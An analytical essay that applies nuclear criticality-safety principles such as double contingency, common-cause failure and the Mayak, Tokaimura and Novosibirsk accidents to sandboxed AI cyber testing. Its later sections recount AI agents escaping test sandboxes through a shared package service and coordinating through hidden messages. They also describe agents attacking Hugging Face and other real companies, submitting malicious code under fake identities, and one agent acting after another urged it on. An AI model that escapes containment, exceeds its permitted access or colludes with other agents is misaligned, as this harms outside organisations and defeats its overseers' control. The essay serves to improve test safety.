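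Double contingency makes accidents rare but does not rule them out, even when a plant applies it perfectly. An accident in a process that on paper requires two independent changes may therefore be a coincidence. Suppose each of two independent controls is out of action on one day in a thousand. Both will be out on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. An industry with a hundred such processes should expect this about once in 27 years.

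Russia and the United States had fifteen accidents from 1957 to 1965. For coincidental control failures to cause that many, the two countries would have needed thousands of such processes or much less reliable controls. The case histories suggest simpler explanations. At Mayak, controls had lapsed before the accident began, and at Tokaimura, they failed together. In both cases, there was less protection than the number of controls on paper implied.

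The lack of single-cause accidents is also ambiguous. Plants may have guarded successfully against single failures, so that only combinations of failures caused accidents, or investigators may nearly always find more than one cause.

### The hindsight objection

There is good reason to doubt the investigators' method, because anyone who examines a serious accident can keep asking why it happened until several causes appear, with no natural stopping point. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that drawing lessons from the accidents was "necessarily subjective", since reports often recorded what operators did but seldom what they were thinking. The physical evidence has gaps too. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999) found the descriptions of 21 accidents too thin to justify detailed modelling, although hand calculations confirmed that the reported conditions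 were credible.

A second difficulty is that the record includes only operations that ended in accidents. Telling whether inexperienced crews or ignored limits make accidents more likely would require knowing how often plants with the same weaknesses operated without one. JCO's workers, for example, had dissolved uranium in buckets several times before 1999 without an accident. Many of the 22 accidents happened during non-routine work, but nobody knows what share of all work was non-routine, and McLaughlin and colleagues say the numbers are too small for strong conclusions.

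This objection applies most strongly to claims about how much a given weakness raises the risk, and much less to the physical explanation of a particular accident. The 45 litres of solution at Tokaimura would have been far below critical in the narrow columns, whatever the crew believed about mass limits. That conclusion follows from physics and could have been reached the day before the accident. The record is therefore more reliable for identifying controls that would have worked than for explaining why people abandoned them.

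### A scrubber in South Carolina

Near misses supply some of the cases missing from the accident record, those in which controls failed but no accident followed. In its review of the Tokaimura accident, the NRC concluded that its oversight made a similar accident unlikely at American plants and needed no changes. No American process accident has happened since. In 2016, however, Westinghouse discovered that part of the ventilation system at its fuel plant near Columbia, South Carolina, had lost double contingency, possibly for years.

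The equipment was a scrubber, a large chamber that cleans the air from several processes by spraying it with liquid. Because the chamber is wide and wet, the plant could not rely on geometry or on keeping water out. Its only protection was keeping the mass of uranium low. The limit for the scrubber's inlet section was 29 kilograms, the smallest amount that could go critical as a sphere surrounded by water and mixed with water in the proportion most favorable to a chain reaction.

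*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016) describes what the plant counted as its two contingencies. The first was a significant amount of uranium entering the ducts. Vacuum breaks, overflow drains and a vertical rise in the pipework were supposed to prevent this. The second was that uranium building up in the scrubber. Sprays were meant to wash it away, and staff sampled the liquid monthly and inspected the chamber annually.

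Both contingencies depended on the plant engineers' assumptions that little uranium would reach the scrubber and that most of what did would dissolve. A good deal got in, and it formed a mostly insoluble compound. The sprays could not wash it away, and samples of the liquid could not reveal a solid deposit on the walls. Staff who inspected the ducts found material, including 64 kilograms on one occasion in March 2015, but nobody told the criticality safety department how much. The plant's hazard analysis had never considered a slow build-up.

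NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 6, 2002* (2002) describes an earlier warning at a plant with the same licence number, where staff found material and liquid in the ducts of another scrubber system. The licensee described its double contingency protection to NRC in terms similar to those it used later, saying that good design and operation would prevent accumulation and that visual inspections or gamma surveys would detect any that occurred.

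In late May and early June 2016, workers removed 197 kilograms of material from the inlet. The first laboratory results, on 30 May, indicated that it contained a lot of uranium, but the plant restarted the scrubber on 2 June. It was mid-July before staff accepted that the deposit had exceeded the limit and reported it. The deposit contained about 87 kilograms of uranium, three times the limit. After another restart, staff found that a second section of the scrubber had also gone over its limit.

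Westinghouse and NRC disagreed about how close the plant had come to an accident. Westinghouse calculated a k-eff of about 0.89 and estimated that reaching its licence limit of 0.98 would take another 310 kilograms of uranium. NRC's inspectors doubted the calculation because the chemical composition was uncertain, the assumed enrichment was below the plant's normal level, and nobody had shown that the computer code was reliable for this compound. The inspectors' own modelling indicated that the material could have gone critical if somebody had heaped it into a hemisphere. It stayed subcritical because most of it lay in a trough, and the inspectors wrote that it had probably ended up there "by luck and not by design".

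Harrison and Smith, who both worked for the NRC, describe a second piece of luck in *Perceived Low Risk Processes Can Be Important*. Operators had been told to keep pressure-washing the slabs of material until they dissolved, which might have produced a more dangerous arrangement if it had worked. The NRC missed the problem, they explain, because its reviewers and inspectors concentrated on processes that plants rated as high risk. Westinghouse had rated the scrubber as low risk because it assumed that little uranium would collect there. The NRC's oversight thus relied on the same mistaken assumption as the two contingencies it was supposed to check.

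Westinghouse (2016) said there were no injuries or actual safety consequences. In August 2017, the NRC issued an order that committed the company to improvements but imposed no fine, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse fuel facility receives order from US NRC*.

The Columbia case is a useful comparison because it involved the same unverified assumptions, poor communication and weak management as the fatal accidents, but nobody was hurt. Those weaknesses alone cannot explain why one plant has an accident and another does not. The immediate difference at Columbia was the shape of a pile of sludge, and nobody was controlling that shape.

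It also shows that a plant can lose double contingency without adding to the accident count, though how often this happens is hard to establish. Harrison and Smith report similar conditions elsewhere at Columbia and at other fuel facilities. According to an NRC report quoted in WISE Uranium Project's *Nuclear Fuel Fabrication*, criticality was still among the most common subjects of event reports from American fuel plants in 2019. But such reports vary greatly in seriousness, and some turn out to describe no danger. In April 2026 the Columbia plant reported fuel pellets in its drain piping as an unanalysed condition (SRS Watch, 2026). According to the notice reproduced by the WISE Uranium Project, the plant soon withdrew the report because a new evaluation found that a criticality accident there was not credible.

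The weaknesses behind such events persist. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025), which oversees safety at American defence nuclear sites, wrote that difficulty retaining contractors' staff had affected the consistent use of criticality controls. The long gap since the Tokaimura accident is encouraging, but it may be partly due to safety margins and luck.

### Near misses and alarms in AI tests

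Published reports of incidents in offensive cyber tests have the same gap as the criticality record. They describe runs in which a model reached a real system, but give little information about how many other runs had the same fault without an out-of-scope action. Testers can fill this gap more easily than plant operators could, because software can log every run and every connection. If testers checked each control before and after a run, they could count the times a control had lapsed without an incident. They could then estimate how often each control fails, which is not possible from the nuclear record.

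The Tokaimura accident also suggests that testers should install an alarm even when they are confident in a sandbox. JCO's regulator ruled out an accident, so the plant had no criticality alarm and people lost time working out what had happened. Most of the 22 reactions continued after the first burst, and McLaughlin and colleagues credit alarms and prompt evacuation with saving lives. A test plan that treats an open internet connection as impossible can create the same problem, because nobody will be watching for traffic. An alarm on outgoing connections would be most valuable when that assumption is wrong.

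## "Unlikely": how rare a failure must be, and how long that judgement lasts

Knowing how often a control lapses is useful only if there is a limit to compare it with. In the double contingency principle, the word "unlikely" sets that limit. The NRC defines it as rarely or never in the life of the plant, which is stricter than it sounds because a plant carries out many operations in its lifetime. If a valve sticks once in 10,000 uses and a plant uses it 300 times a year for forty years, it can be expected to stick about once in that time.

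The definition contains no probability. While NRC was writing the regulation, industry representatives asked it not to attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency, and NRC's guidance gives none. The same regulation uses "unlikely" with a different meaning in its limits on accidents with intermediate consequences. DOE is wary of numbers too. The entry for "credible" in DOE's *Definitions And Acronyms* (2007), the glossary to its guidelines for safety evaluations, says that a numerical probability for an event is usually hard to justify because reliable statistics are generally lacking.

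### What makes an event unlikely

The NRC wants engineers to point to objective attributes of the controls rather than a number. They should look at how much margin there is, whether a second control backs up the first and works in a different way, and whether heat, corrosion or anything else nearby could degrade either one.

NRC accepts a written limit of four drums to a stack in an area where the drums are very heavy and no forklift can lift one any higher. An inspector can check how high the forklifts can reach with such a load. NRC rejects a glovebox whose written mass limit is almost equal to the smallest amount that can go critical. There, a small slip is enough to cause an accident, and the only reason to call that slip unlikely is confidence in the workers.

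The plant must also keep its controls reliable, for example through maintenance, functional tests and training. If an event judged unlikely does happen, the NRC generally takes it as a sign that the design is deficient and needs correcting.

NRC's *Unlikely Events*, the file on a safety issue that the agency closed in 2001, covers gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. Inspectors found that these plants were counting certain events as one of their two contingencies only because they considered them unlikely, with no specific control to make them so. At the Portsmouth plant, one such event was the failure of a bank of evaporators that had a history of failing.

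According to NRC, few events are unlikely in themselves, apart from external ones such as earthquakes and floods. Other unlikely events are unlikely only because of particular features of the equipment or procedures, and a plant that has not identified those features is relying on undeclared controls. The licensee asked ANSI, the American standards body, which agreed with NRC.

The NRC considered the problem isolated and of low safety significance, and expected new regulations to bring more systematic analysis. That may have been too optimistic. Fifteen years later, the Columbia plant was still relying on an unchecked assumption that little uranium would reach its scrubber.

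DOE's *Review Guide for Criticality Safety Evaluations* (1999) sorts failures by whether they can count as a contingency on their own. Earthquakes, floods, fires that set off sprinklers, and the failure of a drain meant to stop solution from collecting generally can. The failure of a single administrative control, such as a missed signature, a misplaced container or a slightly oversized batch, generally cannot. Two such failures together probably can, if they are independent. In DOE's example, one person signs that the valves are correctly aligned, and a second person, at least as qualified, checks them at a different time. DOE has since archived the guide, but in its 2005 guidance NRC is similarly sceptical of single operator actions.

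If an engineer cannot show that an event is unlikely, DOE treats it as part of normal operation. The analysis then assumes that the event will happen, and the process must stay safe when it does. DOE also asks engineers to describe each contingency precisely. An engineer who lists "overbatching" has to defend the claim that any excess, however small, is unlikely. If the engineer lists "double batching" instead, small excesses count as routine and only a doubled batch has to be unlikely, which is much easier to defend.

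The 1978 accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine shows the risk of judging a failure unlikely only because workers are trusted to avoid it. Operators kept plutonium ingots in containers large enough to hold more than a critical mass. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the plant assumed that its operators were too proficient and disciplined to load a container with more than twice the limit.

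On 13 December, an operator under pressure to finish asked a colleague to help move some ingots, which the procedures did not allow. The colleague, who had no written instructions, put the wrong ingot in a container that already held the one ingot allowed there. The first operator came back and, without checking, added two more, bringing the total to about 10.7 kilograms of plutonium. Nothing about the container's shape or size had made this difficult. The fourth ingot started a chain reaction, and the operator later lost both arms up to the elbows.

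### Approval for 36 per cent

Even a well-founded judgement that a failure is unlikely applies only to the process the engineers studied. At the Novosibirsk Chemical Concentration Plant in Russia, the process changed in several ways over more than a decade while the approval stayed the same.

The plant made fuel rods from uranium dioxide and aluminium. Workers etched the rods in chemical baths, which removed a little uranium along with the surface defects. They drained the used solution into a collection vessel and pumped it through about 100 metres of pipe to two receiver vessels. These were tall, flat tanks designed to be 100 millimetres thick. They were approved for uranium enriched to at most 36 per cent. McLaughlin and colleagues recount that in about 1986 the plant switched to 90 per cent without consulting the nuclear regulator.

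Nobody measured how much uranium was in the used solution. The building had no means of doing so because, according to the design and the records, all the equipment except the baths had a safe shape. Nobody monitored the pipes for deposits either. The plant treated the whole building as a single area in its annual inventory, and the amount each batch left behind was too small to show up. Meanwhile the receiver vessels were slowly bulging, for reasons that investigators never established, and in places became 132 millimetres thick.

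The plant had one clear warning in 1996, when workers opened the collection vessel and found a solid deposit of 5.5 kilograms. Some of the uranium in it was enriched to only 36 per cent, so the deposit had been forming for more than ten years. The logical next step was to search the pipes and the receiver vessels, but the plant did not, mainly because the safety limits for that equipment did not require anyone to look for uranium there.

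On 15 May 1997, after a routine transfer, the receiver vessels went critical. Staff pumped in a boron solution, but the reaction started again that evening. Six bursts occurred in about 26 hours before a circulating solution of lithium chloride stopped the reaction permanently. Nobody received a significant dose, and the plant replaced both vessels.

According to the design calculations, the two vessels could not go critical with less than 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but workers recovered only about 17 kilograms. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the accident to the gradual build-up of deposits combined with the bulging, rather than to the switch to 90 per cent enrichment. A review in 1986 that only repeated the calculation for the higher enrichment would have missed both causes, because it would have used the design thickness and assumed clean vessels.

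An inspection might have done better. The uranium in the receiver vessels had an average enrichment of 70 per cent. If it was a mixture of only the two grades, more than a third of it, about 9 kilograms, dated from before the switch, and anyone who opened the vessels in 1986 could have found it.

DOE tells its reviewers to compare the analysis with the plant as it is, and to concentrate on the dimensions that affect the reaction. For a ring-shaped tank, the thickness of the ring matters a great deal and the height hardly at all. DOE also warns that it is harder to call an accident unlikely in an ageing plant, where drawings may be inaccurate, nobody may know how much residue the equipment contains, and experienced operators may have left. At Novosibirsk, the important dimension had changed by up to a third and the amount of residue was unknown. After the accident, the plant began checking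 both regularly.

### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also relied for too long on an earlier judgement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 that compared an existing simulated network with a new one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across the two networks. Each model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out many steps by itself.

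As was standard in its cyber testing, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, which kept them away from the institute's other systems. AISI did not tell the agents to leave real people and systems alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

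Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on the vigilance of people outside the test.

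AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier generations of models, and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Much as at Novosibirsk, the equipment stayed the same while what went into it became more potent. But AISI had no figure for a new model comparable to uranium enrichment, which the fuel plant knew had risen from 36 to 90 per cent and whose effect on critical mass it could have looked up.

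With the connection open and the classifiers off, normal operation was a single change away from an out-of-scope action. An agent only had to turn from the simulated network to a real target. This happened in about 8 per cent of runs, which is far from unlikely, and the rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
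| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 44 runs without an event in the last row are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as one event in fifteen runs. A short clean record with earlier models could therefore have hidden a substantial risk, even before anyone introduced a new model.

In a number of runs, AISI misconfigured the task, which misled the agent into treating out-of-scope actions as the only way to succeed. This probably encouraged some of the behaviour, but it cannot explain all of it, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

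Commentators disagree about how surprising this was. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this extensive and severe. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given the two settings. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made much the same point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, defended the experiment as good science and reasonable practice, but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

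Willison and Mitchell had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI had publicly disclosed on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached a real company. That was a warning, but four days is not long to review a testing programme, and escaping a closed sandbox is a different failure from misusing an open connection.

The nuclear approach depends less on this kind of foresight, because analysts identify which control makes the change unlikely. Here the only preventive control was the models' own training, which nobody had shown to be reliable enough for the purpose. By DOE's reasoning, an agent turning towards a real target was therefore part of normal operation, and the test had no contingencies on that path.

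DOE's advice to describe contingencies precisely is useful here too. AISI notes that agents often explore a test environment to find out what they can reach. A test should expect and withstand this exploration, just as a process should withstand a slightly oversized batch. A plan that lists "the agent misbehaves" as its unlikely event will therefore fail almost at once. Testers could use a control to support the claim that a more specific event, such as "the agent sends a message to a real person", is unlikely, and then check that claim.

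### Connections left open by mistake

Other tests were supposed to have no internet connection. In August 2026 Meta confirmed that, during cybersecurity testing, one of its models had hacked another company by exploiting a vulnerability in a third-party service (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that the model had internet access because of a mistake by Meta's evaluation partner.

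Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping different failures together, because AISI had enabled internet access on purpose while Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests by accident. The accidental cases are the harder test of the word "unlikely", because a planner would list an open connection as an unlikely change.

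The evidence so far does not support classifying such a failure as unlikely. Anthropic (2026) has traced incidents in four evaluations, the earliest in January, to connections that should have been closed. One outside firm built all four evaluations, so the incidents may stem from a single misunderstanding that lasted for months. Even so, Meta's case shows that this kind of mistake was not unique to one developer.

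On DOE's reasoning, a developer that cannot show why an open connection is unlikely in its own tests should treat the connection as normally open. Closing it is still worthwhile, just as a plant still tries to prevent slightly oversized batches, but an open connection would no longer count as one of the two contingencies. The plan would have to ensure that, even with the connection open, an out-of-scope action would require two other unlikely changes.

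### Ten thousand runs

A failure that is rare in one run may be quite likely in a large programme. Suppose each run has the same chance, p, of causing an out-of-scope action, and the runs are independent. The chance that one run passes without such an action is 1 − p, and the chance that N runs all do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one out-of-scope action is therefore:

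P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Anthropic's first review, in July 2026, covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company found that six had affected real organisations, which gives a p of about 0.00004, or one run in 23,500.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one out-of-scope action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
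| 100,000 | 99% |

These figures illustrate how a small chance accumulates, but they do not predict what will happen in anyone's next 10,000 runs, partly because the six runs were not independent. Four of them were attempts at the same exercise, and all four attacked the same company. When harmful runs cluster like this, a programme is more likely than the formula implies to have none, but if it has one, it is also more likely to have several. If the four count as a single event, there were three events in 141,006 runs, and the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs falls from 35 to 19 per cent.

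The average also combines different set-ups, and a run with a connection left open is far more dangerous than one in a properly closed sandbox. Anthropic has not published how many of the 141,006 runs had a live connection. If only a few thousand did, the rate in those runs was many times higher than one in 23,500, and the rate in the others may have been close to zero.

The count was also incomplete. In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing seven by 481 million gives a rate of one in 69 million, which looks much safer largely because most of those transcripts have little to do with offensive testing. They include training runs and evaluations unrelated to cyber attacks. The choice of which runs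 to count can change the estimated rate by a factor of thousands.

Finally, p varies with the experiment and the model. AISI's rate of 8 per cent, about 2,000 times Anthropic's, came from a small number of runs on hard tasks with internet access deliberately left open. Those runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The risk can also fall with newer models. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two later models.

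The arithmetic is more useful in reverse, to work out how rare a failure must be. NRC's definition refers to the lifetime of a facility. The nearest equivalent for a developer is its whole testing programme, since almost any failure looks unlikely over a single run. For a programme of 141,006 independent runs to have a 90 per cent chance of no out-of-scope action, the chance of such an action in any one run must be below about one in 1.3 million. Showing this by counting alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about four million runs without such an action, all with the same model and set-up, and developers replace their models long before completing that many.

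Testers can therefore use a count to show that a failure is not unlikely, as AISI did after 122 runs, but they can seldom use one to show that it is unlikely enough. Much like the plant engineers who lacked reliable statistics, they have to point to features of the controls, such as a network with no physical route to the internet.

A longer record would not necessarily help either. Novosibirsk transferred solution to its receiver vessels up to 300 times a year, so it could have made some 3,000 transfers without an accident in the decade before 1997. Each transfer could add a little to the deposit, so the danger could grow as the accident-free record got longer. A time limit on the approval, with an inspection before each renewal, would have given the plant a reason to open the vessels. For an offensive test, an approval could cover a named model, a particular set-up and a fixed number of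 runs, and expire when the model or set-up changed or the runs were used up.

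## "Independent": failures that share a cause

Two failures do not satisfy the double contingency principle if one event can cause both, even if each is rare enough. The NRC therefore treats two changes as independent only if neither causes the other or makes it more likely, and no credible common-cause failure could produce both. In their teaching slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause and warn that they can cancel the benefit of a spare.

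An engineer does not have to analyse independent failures that happen together. If somebody wrongly labels two failures as independent, the mistake is hard to catch, because nobody works out whether the process would stay subcritical if both happened.

The NRC generally does not accept related actions as independent if one person performs them or if they use the same equipment. It rejects a process in which a single operator makes all the transfers and two successive batching errors could cause an accident. It accepts a glovebox in which two operators, or an operator and a supervisor, must both confirm that the next addition will stay within the mass limit, provided that an accident would require several breaches of the limit and that these are hard to commit and easy to see.

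### Four ingots in one container

In NRC's glovebox, the second person checks the first. In the 1978 accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine, a fourth plutonium ingot went into a container meant for one. There, a second person took over part of the work instead of checking it, so the plant lost a check. McLaughlin and colleagues record the individual moves, so readers can trace how each error depended on the others.

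The building's general limit was two ingots per container, with a total of 4 kilograms, but the glovebox where the accident happened allowed only one per container. At the start of the shift, the glovebox held seven ingots in seven containers. Six were ready to be moved out, and six new ones were due to come in. The written instructions assigned all these moves to one operator. The rule against helping with somebody else's task meant that the person loading a container had also made the earlier moves and knew what should be in it.

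The operator exchanged the first two ingots correctly, then asked his colleague to replace two finished ingots in another workstation with new ones. The colleague instead moved the one ingot that was supposed to stay into a container with another ingot, put a new ingot in its place, and left the two finished ingots where they were. The operator then mistook the finished ingots for the new ones and added both to the container that now held two. That container was hard to see into because it stood behind others. Seven other people in the area received smaller radiation doses.

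The accident required three surplus ingots, one from the colleague and two from the operator. This would have been more protection than double contingency demands if the errors had been independent, but under NRC's definition they were one contingency because they were linked. Both men's errors began with the request for help, which led the colleague to move ingots without written instructions and the operator to load a container without looking inside, because he assumed his colleague had done as he asked. The colleague's mistake also made the operator's more likely by leaving old ingots where the operator expected new ones.

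These were arguably two independent failures. The operator put two ingots into one container without his colleague making him do so, and that would have broken the limit even if the container had been empty. But he was relying on work he had not checked, and his two ingots alone would almost certainly have stayed subcritical. A container with room for only one ingot would have been an independent safeguard, because its size does not depend on who loads it or what they believe is inside.

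### The cost of a shared cause

The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of how much protection a shared cause removes. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, suggests using it. Let each of two controls fail with probability p, and let b be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause affecting both. The controls can then fail together in two ways. A shared cause can disable both, with probability bp, or two separate failures can coincide, with probability (1 − b)p multiplied by itself:

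P(both fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If each of two controls fails once in a hundred times and a tenth of those failures are shared, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. For fully independent controls it would be 0.0001, so the shared failures make a joint failure about eleven times as likely.

| Chance that one control fails (p) | Shared fraction (b) | Chance that both fail | Multiple of the independent figure |
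|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 101 |

The error from assuming independence grows as the controls improve. If the controls are independent, making both ten times as reliable should reduce joint failures a hundredfold. With b at 0.1, the reduction is only about elevenfold, because nearly all the remaining joint failures come from shared causes.

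A third copy of the same control helps even less. In this simple model a shared cause disables every copy, so adding a third lowers the chance that all of them fail from 0.00108 to 0.00100, or by about 7 per cent. Keeping two controls and halving the shared fraction lowers it to 0.00059. Money for one more safeguard is therefore usually better spent on making the existing two less alike.

It is hard to find a value for b. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear power plants for the NRC. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that, for pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1 per cent of failure-to-start events disable both pumps. Each of those events counts as a failure of both pumps, so they make up about 2 per cent of each pump's failures.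 If b is 0.02 and p is 0.01, both controls would fail together about three times as often as they would if they were independent.

The fraction also depends on the cause of the failure and the type of equipment. About 1.5 per cent of pump failure events that began with a design problem disabled both pumps, compared with about 3.5 per cent of those with environmental causes, such as heat or debris. Ma and colleagues' starting estimates for strainers, which remove debris from water, are two to three times higher than their general ones, perhaps because neighbouring strainers often filter the same dirty water.

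Common-cause failures have become rarer at these plants. The database has about 33 a year for 1997 to 2001 and about three a year for 2017 to 2020, which leaves analysts with fewer events from which to estimate b. AI testers have even less data, since nobody appears to have published comparable figures on sandboxes. Any value they choose for b is a guess, and the 0.1 used above is only an illustration.

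### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Most of the controls in an offensive cyber test are software. Two identical pumps may wear out at different times, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Engineers have tried to avoid this by having different people write the same program separately and comparing the outputs, a method called N-version programming. It should be very reliable if the programmers make unrelated mistakes.

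*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further test cases and compared the results with those of a version they had already tested heavily.

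Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a correct answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 shared failures.

Some pairs were far worse than the average. One version failed 323 times in the million cases, and a version written at the other university failed on every one of those 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would be expected to fail together less than once. As a backup to the first version, the second would have prevented none of its failures.

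About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

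A second version still reduced failures in the experiment. From the published counts, an average version failed about 702 times in a million cases, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. That is roughly 36 times as often as independence predicts, but only about 1/54 as often as a single version failed. It corresponds to a b of a little under 2 per cent, much like the pumps. Some pairs had no failures in common and others shared nearly all of them, so the average is a poor guide to any two particular programs.

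Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. They studied one application, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. They asked that people wait for more evidence before relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake, but they did not claim that it never works.

The idea is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. If one model writes all the versions, however, they share an author, unlike the 27 programs. Sandbox rules and the program that checks them also share an author if a test team asks one model to write both.

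### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, several controls failed at once in a test at OpenAI because they shared a component. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's public products, and without the instructions and automatic reviews that normally restrain a model. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

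OpenAI describes three main technical barriers in its report on the incident. Each run had its own sandbox, and a network block stopped the sandboxes from connecting directly to the internet. The agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI gave them a package service, an internal store that fetched software from outside for them.

| Part of the set-up | Intended purpose | What it shared |
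|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Separate each run from its host machine and from other runs | Many sandboxes could reach the same package service |
| Network block | Prevent direct internet connections | It allowed traffic to the package service, which had its own internet access |
| Package service | Supply software without direct contact with public sources | Many runs used it at the same time |
| Credential for the service | Allow runs to obtain packages | Many runs held the same one until early July |

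According to OpenAI's chronology of the July intrusion, agents reached the public internet through the package service on 8 July, a day before any agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox. The sandbox and the network block both allowed traffic to the service by design, so once the service failed, agents could get past both barriers without breaking either.

The next day, one control briefly held after another had failed, as independent controls should. An agent that had taken control of its host machine tried to connect to the internet, and the network block stopped it. Then the agent got out through the package service as well.

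OpenAI explains that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in the service. All the flaws were in one piece of software, and losing control of that software was enough to open the route, so they don't count as more than one contingency, even if each discovery was unlikely. This resembles NRC's case of related actions that depend on the same equipment.

The shared credential had also linked the runs because agents had used it since May to leave messages for each other in the package service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. The service broke down in early July, which was one of several warnings that OpenAI did not fully understand at the time. Staff rebuilt it and removed the credential from new runs. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again without the credential, through the package service that the runs still shared.

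Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the transcripts at OpenAI's invitation and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. As the investigators understand it, the package service was never designed to keep its users from communicating.

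As in AISI's test, the runs were not independent. Agents passed on credentials and discoveries, so one run's success made the next run more likely to succeed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back because the action seemed unauthorised, then acted after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some agents refused to join in, so the runs did not all fail together, but the 1,200 agents had similar training and could not be counted as 1,200 independent safeguards.

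The test itself also pushed many agents in the same direction. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Broken tasks were a common cause that affected hundreds of runs, even before the agents made contact.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents extended their access using credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used an account at another service to store files. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own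 research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

An early assessment by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, concluded that the whole escalation ran through "a single piece of shared infrastructure" with more access than it needed. OpenAI's later account supports this conclusion for the escape from the test. The conclusion fits what followed less well, because the agents also needed the exposed credentials and the flaws at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped the escalation at the package service, but it had no control over the credentials or the flaws.

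The package service was itself a safety measure, since it existed partly to reduce direct contact with the internet. A similar problem led to a nuclear accident at Windscale in Britain in 1970. A plant there had a U-shaped trap about 7.6 metres deep in its pipework to stop liquid from flowing back and spreading contamination. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the trap also held back a layer of solvent, which collected plutonium from each batch that passed through until the vessel went critical. In both cases, a safeguard against one hazard created a path to another, and analysts who listed it only as a safeguard would have missed the second hazard.

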